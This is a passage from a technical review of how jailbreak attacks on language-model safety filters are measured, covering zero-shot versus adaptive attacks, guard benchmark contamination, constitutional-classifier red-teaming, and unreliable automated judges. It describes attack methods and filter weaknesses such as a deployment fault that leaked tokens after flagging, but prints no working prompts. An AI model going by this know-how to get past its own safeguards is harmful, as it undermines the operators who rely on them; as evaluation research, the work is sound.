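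The finding doesn't depend entirely on Prompt Guard, because o3's pass rates were below 10% for almost every combination of attack and model. However, o3 took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per conversation, while Llama Guard took about 0.03 seconds, so many operators would hesitate to run o3 on all their traffic.

No single deployment corresponds to "at least one filter", because an operator has to choose a filter before the attacks arrive, while the phrase refers to whichever filter worked best against each attack. This is like reporting the best of many attacks, except that it favours the defender. The best filter also changes with the attack. InjecGuard stopped all of the CodeChameleon prompts written for Vicuna, while OpenAI's filter let 81% of them through. But InjecGuard let through more of the AutoDAN prompts for Mistral than OpenAI's filter did.

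If an operator ran all the filters together and blocked every prompt that any of them flagged, the system would also block every harmless prompt in this test.

### Public prompts and newly written ones

If a test uses public prompts, a filter's developers may have trained it on the same ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for signs of this by testing ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 newly written ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as part of someone's job or research. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

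These accuracies combine harmful and harmless prompts, and the public and new sets mix them in very different proportions. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that passes nearly everything therefore classifies about 500 harmless prompts correctly in the public set, but at most 10 in the new set.

Young also reports each guard's accuracy on all harmful prompts and on all harmless prompts, so we can estimate the share of harmful prompts each guard blocked in each set. The estimates below assume that each guard was as accurate on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts overall.

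| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful blocked, public (estimate) | Harmful blocked, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |

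The estimates in the last column have a standard error of about four points, and they could be up to seven points too low if the assumption is wrong. Even so, the drops for Qwen3Guard-8B and WildGuard-7B are far too large to come from the mixture. For LlamaGuard-3-8B, which missed most harmful prompts in both sets, the mixture explains nearly all of a 26-point drop in accuracy.

Young suggests that the drops may be due to contamination, meaning that the guards were trained on the public prompts or close variants of them. The guards that did best on the public prompts generally had the largest drops, which fits this explanation. But Young acknowledges that the study can't prove it, and there are at least two other possible causes.

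The new prompts may be harder than the public ones, so even a guard that had never seen either set might do worse on them. Young wrote them to probe suspected weaknesses and accepts that this could favour attack styles expected to succeed. They were zero-shot, because no guard's answers shaped them, but they were closer to an adaptive attack than the public prompts were.

A guard's developers may also have defined harm differently from Young, even though the people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another. For example, one new prompt asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and many operators would want their filter to allow that question.

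To isolate the effect of contamination, a tester could write new prompts in the same style as the public ones and of similar difficulty, so that the main difference is whether the guard could have been trained on them. Without this control, a large drop in score on new prompts is a good reason to distrust the public score, but it doesn't show how much of that score came from memorization.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from the company Protect AI had a perfect F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, on a test set that overlaps with public data. On 200 prompts from another benchmark, the detector scored zero. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorisation, but the two sets differ in more than how familiar the detector might be with them. The second set consists of plain harmful requests and harmless counterparts, without any jailbreak wording. A detector trained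 to recognise attempts to manipulate a model might ignore such requests even if it had memorised nothing.

Developers can make contamination less likely by testing on recent threats. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) tests a guard in commercial use on six new kinds of threat, three of which had no earlier public benchmark, and keeps the test examples separate from the training data. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) trains its guard, ARBITER, on WildGuardMix, which is also one of its main test collections. It also tests the same version on WildJailbreak, which wasn't used in training, and that result is better evidence that ARBITER can recognise unfamiliar jailbreaks.

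### The case for fixed prompts

Testing filters on fixed prompts takes far less time than running a new search against each filter. In *HarmBench*'s experiments, GCG, a widely used attack that optimises a string of text, needed 20 minutes on a high-end GPU to produce one prompt against a small language model. At that speed, attacking six targets separately with 100 requests each would take 200 hours. By contrast, Llama Guard could check all 417 conversations in the tests by Xin and colleagues in about 12 seconds.

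Fixed prompts also give every filter the same test, so testers can compare verdicts prompt by prompt, which reduces sampling error. In a best-case comparison, one filter may look stronger because the search happened to miss attacks that work on it or used unsuitable settings. An operator who reruns the same prompts after an update can attribute any change in the result to the filter, provided its verdicts are consistent.

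Fixed prompts also represent a common kind of attacker, one who copies a jailbreak from a website and lacks the skill or patience to improve it. Copied jailbreaks can keep working for years. Young's test included jailbreaks that users had shared in 2022 and 2023, and in 2025 the ten guards together still missed about 46% of them. An operator of one of the weaker guards would learn from that test, without running a search, that the guard misses many publicly known jailbreaks.

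A high bypass rate on fixed prompts is evidence that a filter is weak, even without a follow-up test using adaptive attacks. For example, AutoDAN had a 37% bypass rate against OpenAI's filter on Mistral.

### How JailbreakBench and HarmBench treat transferred attacks

JailbreakBench is a public benchmark of attacks and defences, with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), who introduced it, argue that attacks transferred from an undefended model give only a "lower bound" on the worst-case attack success rate, and that a proper test of a defence needs attacks tailored to it.

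Their own first results for defences nevertheless come from transferred prompts. They took the prompts that each attack had found on an undefended model and reran them on the same model with a defence, which they call possibly the simplest type of evaluation. On Vicuna, a filter that blocks improbable-looking text cut the ASR of GCG from 80% to 3%, but it cut the ASR of a random-search attack only from 89% to 88%. The filter caught the strange text that GCG produces as a side effect of its method, which the random-search attack didn't produce.

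Xin and colleagues call the random-search attack "Adaptive". Chao and colleagues also ran it against Erase-and-Check, a defence that applies Llama Guard to the prompt and to shortened copies of it, and the ASR on Vicuna was 24%. In the tests by Xin and colleagues, none of the attack's prompts for Vicuna got past Llama Guard. The teams apparently used different versions of Llama Guard and generated their own prompts, so a 0% pass rate may not hold for other versions of the same attack or filter.

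The JailbreakBench website requires submitters to include their attack prompts so that other researchers can rerun them. The instructions in Ecosyste.ms' *JailbreakBench* entry ask for one prompt per harmful request for each of two models, Vicuna and Llama-2, though submitters may leave some blank. They must label the attack as white-box (with access to the model's internals), black-box (without it) or transfer. To report a result against a defence, they turn on the defence when the benchmark scores the prompts.

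The instructions don't require submitters to have the defence switched on while they optimise the prompts. A leaderboard result for a defended model could therefore be best-case or zero-shot, and the three labels don't show which. For instance, a black-box attack on the undefended model is zero-shot for a filter that the submitter adds afterwards. Developers who contribute a new defence are also asked to submit attack prompts for it, but they have little incentive to find strong ones.

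On the leaderboard, Chao and colleagues report an average of two queries per request for the random-search attack on Vicuna, but this excludes the queries used beforehand to prepare the attack's template and starting text. They give no query counts for transferred or handwritten attacks.

*HarmBench* makes the distinction clearer for language models. Its list of 18 attack methods has separate entries for GCG and "GCG (Transfer)", and does the same for another attack, TAP. It also includes human-written jailbreaks and the plain requests as baselines. However, its experiments cover defences built into the model, such as safety training, so these entries indicate whether an attack was practised on the model, not whether it was practised on a filter.

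The two benchmarks also differ in who supplies the attacks. *HarmBench* provides standard versions, which makes results easier to compare. Chao and colleagues standardised the scoring of defences but left the attacks to submitters, because they expect a good attack to differ between defences. Their approach allows a best-case attack on a filter but doesn't ensure that anyone runs one.

*HarmBench* also has a rule against contamination. It reserves 410 of its 510 harmful requests for testing, and developers may not tune an attack or a defence on those requests or on others with the same meaning. The rule applies to the attack's general settings and to the training of the defence. It can't be meant to stop an attack from optimising a prompt for each test request, because many of the listed attacks work that way. The test requests are public, so the rule relies on developers to keep them out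 of their training data.

### What fixed prompts cannot show

A low bypass rate on fixed prompts may mean only that the filter recognises the disguises in that test, which is why Nasr and colleagues reject static sets as evidence of robustness. Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated the practical success of jailbreaks. Their conclusion is reasonable for people who reuse the exact prompts tested, but the study offers little evidence about attackers who can revise them.

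An average over a fixed set also depends on which attacks are in it. In the *TRACE* benchmark, attacks that encode the request were the hardest for guard models. PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced guards on the benchmark overall, had an F1 score of 29.89% when it judged models' final answers to these attacks. Its average score would therefore be much higher on a test set with few encoded prompts than on one made up mostly of them.

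Old prompts can also fail because the model itself resists them. In the JailbreakBench experiments, a well-known handwritten jailbreak from 2023 had an ASR of 0% on GPT-4 both with the Erase-and-Check filter and with no filter.

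## Tests on deployed systems

Most of the filters in these studies ran on the researchers' own computers or returned a separate verdict for each text. A commercial service gives a tester less information, and its operator can change the filter or close the tester's account at any time. These conditions hinder best-case evaluations much more than zero-shot ones.

### What changes when the filter is hidden and live

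A tester often can't tell which component blocked a prompt. OpenAI's 2026 post on its model GPT-6 Astra describes several layers of protection: the model's own trained refusals, safety classifiers, and offline detection of misuse. If 84 of 100 prompts produce an output, the text filter must have passed at least those 84. It may also have passed some or all of the other 16, which another layer then blocked. A live test therefore usually gives only a lower limit on the text filter's bypass rate. Even this limit can be too high for a system like Claude Fable 5's, which may answer a flagged request with a weaker model.

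A filter's strictness can depend on the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, so the same prompt may work from one account and fail from another. A best-case search produces a series of blocked requests, which could get the account flagged and make the target stricter as the search goes on. A zero-shot test is less likely to get the account flagged because it sends each prompt only once.

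Queries to a paid service also cost money. OptJail's full search against ShieldLM took roughly 1,800 queries for 200 prompts, whereas a zero-shot test of the same prompts takes 200. This difference encourages researchers to choose the zero-shot test, a smaller sample, or both.

The operator may update the filter during the test. In a search that lasts several days, testers could tune an attack against one version and score it against another, which would make a result reported as best-case partly zero-shot. They can check for this by submitting the same few control prompts at the start and end of the test.

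### Which protocol is closer to a real attacker

An attacker who pays for each query and risks a ban each time a prompt is blocked has good reason to develop attacks elsewhere, for example on a downloaded copy of ShieldLM. Many others copy prompts from the internet. A zero-shot test is therefore probably more realistic than a best-case test for an operator who wants to know how much hostile traffic gets through.

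Query costs and account bans only slow a determined attacker, who can open new accounts and spread the queries over weeks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that automated attacks using only a deployed filter's verdicts had succeeded against the best-defended systems. Once one attacker has found a working prompt, others can reuse it without searching themselves. A zero-shot test with prompts optimised against other filters would miss this danger, because the shared prompt was optimised against the target filter.

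Whether the zero-shot or best-case rate is more informative depends on the harm. If each prompt that gets past the filter does a little damage, the typical attacker matters most, so the zero-shot rate is more informative. If a single success could help someone build a weapon, the operator has to plan for the most capable attacker, so the best-case rate is more informative. Many real attackers probably fall between the two, with some access to the target but fewer attempts than a laboratory test allows. A best-case test with five or ten queries per prompt would represent them better than one with 50.

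### OptJail on DALL·E 3

Chen and colleagues tested OptJail on DALL·E 3 without knowing what filters OpenAI used. They optimised the prompts on their own computers, sent them to the public service, and did not revise them based on its responses. The zero-shot bypass rate was 84.0%.

The 2025 version of the study used 50 prompts because access to the service was limited. A rate of 84.0% is 42 of 50, with a standard error of 5.2 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 71% to 92%. The revision also reports 84.0%, for a "subset" of prompts, but doesn't give the sample size. It probably reports the same test, so the wider margin of error for 50 prompts is safer to use.

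The results table lists a bypass rate of 84.0% for both an unknown text filter and an unknown image filter. Two filters are unlikely to have exactly the same rate if measured separately, so Chen and colleagues could probably see only whether the whole system returned an image. If so, the text filter passed at least 84% of the prompts.

The images were also milder than those from the open model FLUX.1-schnell, with an average CLIP score of 0.2647 compared with 0.2762. That average is barely above the 0.26 that OptJail requires during its search, so some of the images probably fell below the threshold. Chen and colleagues suggest that DALL·E 3 may have defences that adjust to the prompt. Or the model may draw such scenes less explicitly whatever the wording. In either case, 84.0% is a bypass rate rather than an ASR.

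Chen and colleagues plan to notify OpenAI and wait 90 days before releasing the prompts. If OpenAI changes its filters in the meantime, a later test with the same prompts might give a much lower rate without showing that the original was wrong.

### Constitutional classifiers against prepared prompts and people

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers have been tested against both prepared prompts and people who could adapt to the classifiers. They are input and output filters trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced them in *Constitutional Classifiers*, and Anthropic added the results of a public challenge to its announcement in February 2025.

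In the human tests, participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. The questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the first test, and only chemical weapons in the other two.

| Test | Filter | Scale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty, two months | Prototype | 183 active participants, about 4,720 hours | No report answered all ten questions |
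| Prepared prompts | Updated version | 10,000 generated prompts | ASR fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Public challenge, seven days | Demonstration version | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | Four people passed all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |

The three tests did not all use the same system. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product, while the updated version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The bounty's result and the updated version's small increase in refusals therefore describe different filters.

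In the bounty, Anthropic told participants how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. Participants submitted 113 reports, nine of which answered more than six of the ten questions by this standard. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five. The estimate of 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) comes from usage logs and participants' own accounts.

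One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the attack relied on a fault in the deployment. The system could release up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the output filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this as a failure of the classifier, though a real attacker could have exploited it. A test of the classifier alone would have missed the fault.

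The prepared prompts included strong known attacks and some designed to evade classifiers. Sharma and colleagues kept only those that worked on a model trained to be helpful without safety training, so ineffective prompts can't explain the low ASR. They also set aside 5,681 prompts built with techniques that hadn't been used to train the filters. But they chose the blocking thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their "jailbreaking dataset", subject to limits on false alarms. If that dataset included the test prompts, the 4.4% may be slightly too low. The prompts covered only ten questions, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated prompts would.

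Sharma and colleagues also reran a sample of prompts from the bounty. The ASR was about 14% with the model's safety training alone, 0.5% with the prototype classifiers, and lower still with an improved version. They caution that participants never targeted the improved version. The comparison therefore favours that version, because its result was zero-shot while the prototype faced prompts developed against it.

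No single technique in the prepared set got answers to all ten questions, but a participant in the public challenge found a universal jailbreak within a week. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline. Testing with the prepared prompts showed that the filter stopped most known kinds of attack, but it couldn't show whether people would find a new one.

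The gap between these results can't be expressed in percentage points, because the 4.4% is a share of prompts, while one universal jailbreak among 339 participants is a share of people. In Anthropic's chart, 339 is the number who passed the first question, so it may exclude people who tried and failed at that stage.

Anthropic points out two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. A real attacker would have to judge the answers without help, and might lose access or face an updated filter. But real attackers could have more time and stronger motives than people competing for a prize.

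Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks because an attack that gets answers to only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying weakness. Sharma and colleagues chose this goal because they were concerned about non-experts who need reliable help with many steps. Based on their most successful participant, they assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If a project needs ten such answers and the steps are independent, the chance of getting them all is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

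The assumption that all steps are equally hard is doubtful. The hardest question was answered in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. Someone who needed only the easier answers would face much weaker protection, so Willison's objection is a good reason to publish results for each question as well as for universal jailbreaks.

### Later versions of the classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues used paid red-teaming to compare the original design with three newer ones. Participants had eight questions, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

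| Design | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One filter reading prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The two-stage filter uses a small classifier to choose which conversations a larger one examines. The production version replaces the small classifier with a tool that reads the model's internal activations, so it is no longer purely a text filter. In about 1,736 hours of testing this version, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

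Cunningham and colleagues describe this as the strongest result of the four, but the counts are too small to rank the designs reliably. If the original and production versions were equally vulnerable, the production version would still do at least this well about 15% of the time. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were as vulnerable as the original, their share of the vulnerabilities would be this low less than 5% of the time. However, the designs protected different models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half the questions before testing the last two.

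The results also depend on who does the testing. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions against the two-stage filter, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort. The bounty results alone would have made the filter look more robust than it was.

### How laboratories and AISI report robustness in 2026

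Laboratories often report results on a fixed set of prompts. OpenAI's post gives GPT-6 Astra a refusal rate of 91.5% on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates measure refusals by the models, so they can't be used as bypass rates for the filters around them. They are useful for tracking changes between models because both took the same kind of test.

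Such comparisons depend on where the prompts came from. OpenAI also uses regression tests, which rerun jailbreaks found in earlier testing to check that a new model resists them. These jailbreaks were included because they worked on an older system, so that system will look weak on them. The new model may have different weaknesses that they don't expose. OpenAI partly addresses this by also running new automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI compares the models on difficult requests from real users and human red-teamers. These requests are closer to actual use but may still miss attacks tailored to the new model.

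Results from adaptive attackers are a better guide to what a persistent person could do, but they need to be reported with the number of attempts allowed. One way is to give the success rate after one attempt, ten attempts and so on, so that readers can choose the figure that matches an operator's limit on blocked requests. A single percentage is ambiguous unless it is labelled as a share of attempts or of requests. If a tester makes ten attempts on each of 5,000 requests and succeeds once on each of 100 requests, the success rate is 0.2% of attempts but 2% of requests.

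*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) red-teamed Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts, and found static attacks far weaker than adaptive ones. Three judge models rechecked every apparent success and decided by majority vote. The recheck matters because, with so many attempts, even a small rate of judging errors could create many false successes.

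Anthropic also reports robustness by the severity of what testers found, and for Fable 5.1 it reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". This is more informative about potential harm than a percentage, but how much it shows depends on how hard people looked and how the company defines "critical". Such definitions can be disputed. In June 2026, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, while Anthropic said the result was not a real jailbreak.

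The definition of a false positive can also vary. The usual definition covers any harmless request that a filter blocks, while Anthropic uses the term for blocked uses that a classifier "is not intended to block". In its explanation of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic says it expects to block penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, until it can better identify trusted users. Blocking a legitimate test would be a false positive under the usual definition but not under Anthropic's. Two laboratories could therefore report different false-positive rates for filters that behave identically.

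AISI often tests whether experts can find a universal jailbreak at all. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's experts found one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. This is strong evidence that the safeguards could be broken, but a yes-or-no result doesn't show whether a system took minutes or weeks to break.

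### Hours to a bypass

Measuring how long attackers take to find a jailbreak can reveal differences between systems that attack success rate alone would miss. AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. For requests about biological misuse, an expert took 10 minutes to find one on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Both attacks worked well once found.

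The expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system, which is close to a zero-shot attack. The second system took seven hours because it required a new jailbreak. The roughly 40-fold increase therefore shows how much harder the task became for that expert, but not how much longer a best-case search would take on the second system than on the first.

The time needed to jailbreak a system also varies with the subject of the requests. AISI found that breaking the same model could take much longer for biological misuse than for other topics, so a single time in hours shouldn't be used to describe a whole system. A novice would probably need much longer than an expert on any topic.

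Reports of successful attacks can understate the effort involved because they leave out the people who failed. The person who found the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production classifiers reported spending 30 hours on it, while all participants spent about 1,736 hours in total. Neither figure predicts how long the next attacker will take, especially if the first one shares the method.

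Automation makes the hours spent on an attack harder to interpret. An expert may spend an afternoon setting up a search that then runs for days and sends thousands of queries. A report that gives only the expert's time would understate the resources the attack used. An operator would also need the number of queries to judge whether monitoring could have caught it.

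## Reviews of measurement practice, and when two bypass rates can be compared

Two reviews discuss when one attack success rate (ASR) can be compared with another. Both are about language models rather than filters, but a filter's bypass rate depends on most of the same measurement choices as an ASR.

### Two reviews of attack success rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the method must measure those quantities accurately. They liken a breach of the first condition to a medical trial that compares one group's three-year survival with another's two-year survival, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix.

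Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 31% for GCG. Huang and colleagues' attack varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. It drew 392 answers to each request and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, while GCG got one answer per request. If each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers would include at least one harmful answer 98% of the time. The 58-point gap therefore can't show which attack is better. GCG produces a series of candidate prompts as it runs, so Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting a success for GCG if any of 392 candidates works.

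They also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. In the study that supplied the requests, the unmodified requests had an ASR of 31% with one attempt, but the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but much of the best jailbreak's lead over the unmodified requests may have come from the extra attempts.

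The same 160 requests illustrate a failure of the second condition. Chouldechova and colleagues considered one of the ten requests on political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. A filter that passed the two acceptable requests would be working correctly, but a tester would record two bypasses.

Chouldechova and colleagues include the choice between direct and transfer attacks among the conditions that define an ASR. By their first condition, a best-case rate and a zero-shot rate estimate different quantities. Comparing them can show how much access to the target helps, which is what a transfer matrix measures, but not which of two attacks or filters is better.

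Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, look for noise and bias in each of three stages of evaluation. In one example, implementation details alone moved an ASR between 71% and 85%. Sampling error can be similarly large. With 150 prompts, a measured rate of 78% has a 95% interval of about 71% to 84%. They also found that the choice of judge can change results by up to 25%. They recommend matching attack budgets, separating attacks that try once from attacks that try many times, and considering how many harmless requests a defence refuses. The 14-point spread from implementation details is wider than any gap between protocols in the OptJail matrix, so a gap of a few points between two papers is weak evidence about either protocol.

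### How often automated judges are wrong

A tester needs a judge to decide whether an output was harmful or a prompt kept its meaning.

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers from HarmBench. Precision is the share of answers a judge calls harmful that people also call harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers the judge catches. Gao's figures imply that people labelled about 45% of the answers harmful. The last column gives the ASR each judge would have produced, calculated from the same figures.

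| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

Gao suggests multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier this gives 44%, close to the human figure. For Qwen2.5-7B it hardly changes the 8%, because that judge errs mainly by missing harmful answers. The three general models were small and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so stronger judges may do better, but they can also overstate the ASR. In *Into the Gray Zone* (2026), GPT-5 overstated the human-rated ASR by 25 points and Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 15, though on a sample of 20 these gaps amount to only five and three answers.

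Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found that judges performed much worse. They collected 6,642 human labels on answers produced by five attacks on four models, then tested four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. One was the HarmBench classifier, which was 90% accurate in Gao's test.

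The difference probably comes largely from the choice of answers. To save labelling effort, Schwinn and colleagues kept only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. That removed the plain refusals, which any judge should get right. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to the answers that look like successes, and a judge's accuracy over all answers would be higher. But the answers that look like successes are the ones that determine an ASR. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful, or about 22%. (The paper attaches the 78% and 22% to the wrong groups, but it also states that labels become rarer as harmfulness increases.)

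Judge errors matter more as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attack that produces 100 harmless answers to a request has a 63% chance of at least one false success. Schwinn and colleagues give a comparison in which Best-of-N, an attack that samples many random variations, had the highest reported ASR but the lowest after they corrected for precision. Biroli hand-checked answers from a test with 10,000 variations per request. Only 14% of the answers flagged by a judge called Granite were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench classifier. On the 20 hardest requests, people found harm in 2 of 97 labelled answers that only Granite had flagged, so almost all of Granite's extra successes there were errors.

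A best-case test that judges every attempt gets more false successes than a zero-shot test that judges one answer per prompt, so judge error may explain part of the gap between their ASRs, even if both tests use the same judge. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction that allows for both missed harm and false alarms:

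corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that the judge calls harmless. Measuring either one requires answers that people have labelled.

An example from Chouldechova and colleagues shows why one set of labels may not be enough. Two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first system, and 90% and 70% on the second, so the expected ASR from its labels is 46% for the first and 60% for the second. The formula returns 50% for both when the tester uses each system's own error rates. If the tester reuses the first system's error rates for the second, the "corrected" figure for the second is 73%, further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 60%.

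*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that such reuse assumes the judge makes the same errors on every model, and warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. With a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 52%, the denominator is 0.07, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by about 14 points. The formula also applies only to single answers. To correct a best-of-many rate, the tester needs the error rate of the whole selection procedure.

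Some judges give different verdicts on the same jailbreak prompt. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) had judges evaluate each prompt ten times and counted a success only if all ten verdicts were "harmful". ASRs were 12 to 24 points lower than with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from the judge's randomness. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same, although the test had only ten prompts.

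Requiring a prompt to pass ten out of ten retests is a strict standard when the filter's answers vary. A prompt that passes 90% of the time would meet it only 35% of the time. The average pass rate on retest is easier to compare with an ordinary bypass rate.

### Whether the prompt kept its harmful meaning

A bypass rate also counts rewordings that no longer ask for anything harmful, although the filter is right to pass them.

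Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, describe a similar failure on the output side. They tested eight attacks on three language models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translates the request into less widely spoken languages. Its ASR was 96.0%, the highest of the eight, when they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. It was 2.7%, the lowest, when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answer was. They also read the 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

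The remedy is to score every attack against the original request. McKenzie and colleagues gave their judge the unmodified request alongside the final answer, so an attack that changed the subject would fail. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) sets four conditions for success. The first is relevance to the original harmful intent, and the others are factual accuracy, the right order of steps and enough detail to be usable. Only relevance is essential for a bypass rate, because the other three depend on the model behind the filter.

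The tester should count the prompts that both pass the filter and keep their meaning, because separate percentages for each don't give that number. If 90% of prompts pass and 80% keep their meaning, the share that do both could be anywhere from 70% to 80%. The prompts that lose their meaning may well be concentrated among the passes, since the easiest way past a filter is to stop asking for harm. A long best-case search has more chances to lose the meaning than a single rewording, so a test without a meaning check may exaggerate the advantage of access to the target.

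A prompt that gets past a filter with its meaning intact may still do no harm. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests filters for robots and similar systems, 22.08% of attacks got past a guardrail called MADRA and 13.41% led to a hazardous outcome. For another guardrail, RoboSafe, the rates were 7.24% and 5.75%.

Two filters with the same bypass rate can also let through very different amounts of harm. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) tested a score for harmful intent on 100 disguised harmful prompts. Without the score, 27.0% of the prompts produced a harmful answer. Among those the score let through, 35.4% did, because the score had disproportionately blocked prompts that would have failed anyway. A second score, trained to predict whether an attack would succeed, let through the same share of prompts, but only 6.2% of those produced a harmful answer.

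### Two attacks on one filter

To find out which of two attacks is stronger, a tester should run both under the same protocol with the same budget. A best-case test compares how dangerous the attacks are when the attacker can query the target filter. A zero-shot test compares them when the attacker can't, and it should use the same source filter for both attacks.

Nguyen and colleagues show that changing the budget can reverse which of two attacks succeeds more often. On the model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request could draw up to 25 answers per request and succeeded on 64% of requests. DeepInception, which uses a fictional scenario, could draw only one and succeeded on 32%. When each could draw up to five, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers alone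 doesn't explain the reversal.

Mixing protocols introduces a bias that is easy to calculate. Suppose two attacks have these true bypass rates on filter t:

| Attack | Best case | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 55% |
| New | 75% | 50% |

The old attack is five points better under either protocol. But if the developers of the new attack optimise it on t and reuse published prompts for the old one, their table will show 75% against 55%, a 20-point lead for the new attack. In the notation used earlier, with s as the old attack's source filter and the budget left out, the reported lead is

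B_new(t, t) − B_old(s, t) = [B_new(t, t) − B_old(t, t)] + [B_old(t, t) − B_old(s, t)]

The first bracket is the real difference, −5 points. The second is the 25 points the old attack gains from access to t. The bias therefore depends on the old attack and is the same however well the new attack works. If the old attack uses fixed prompts, the second bracket is zero, but part of the new attack's lead may still come from its access to the filter. This may be a problem in OptJail's comparison with earlier attacks.

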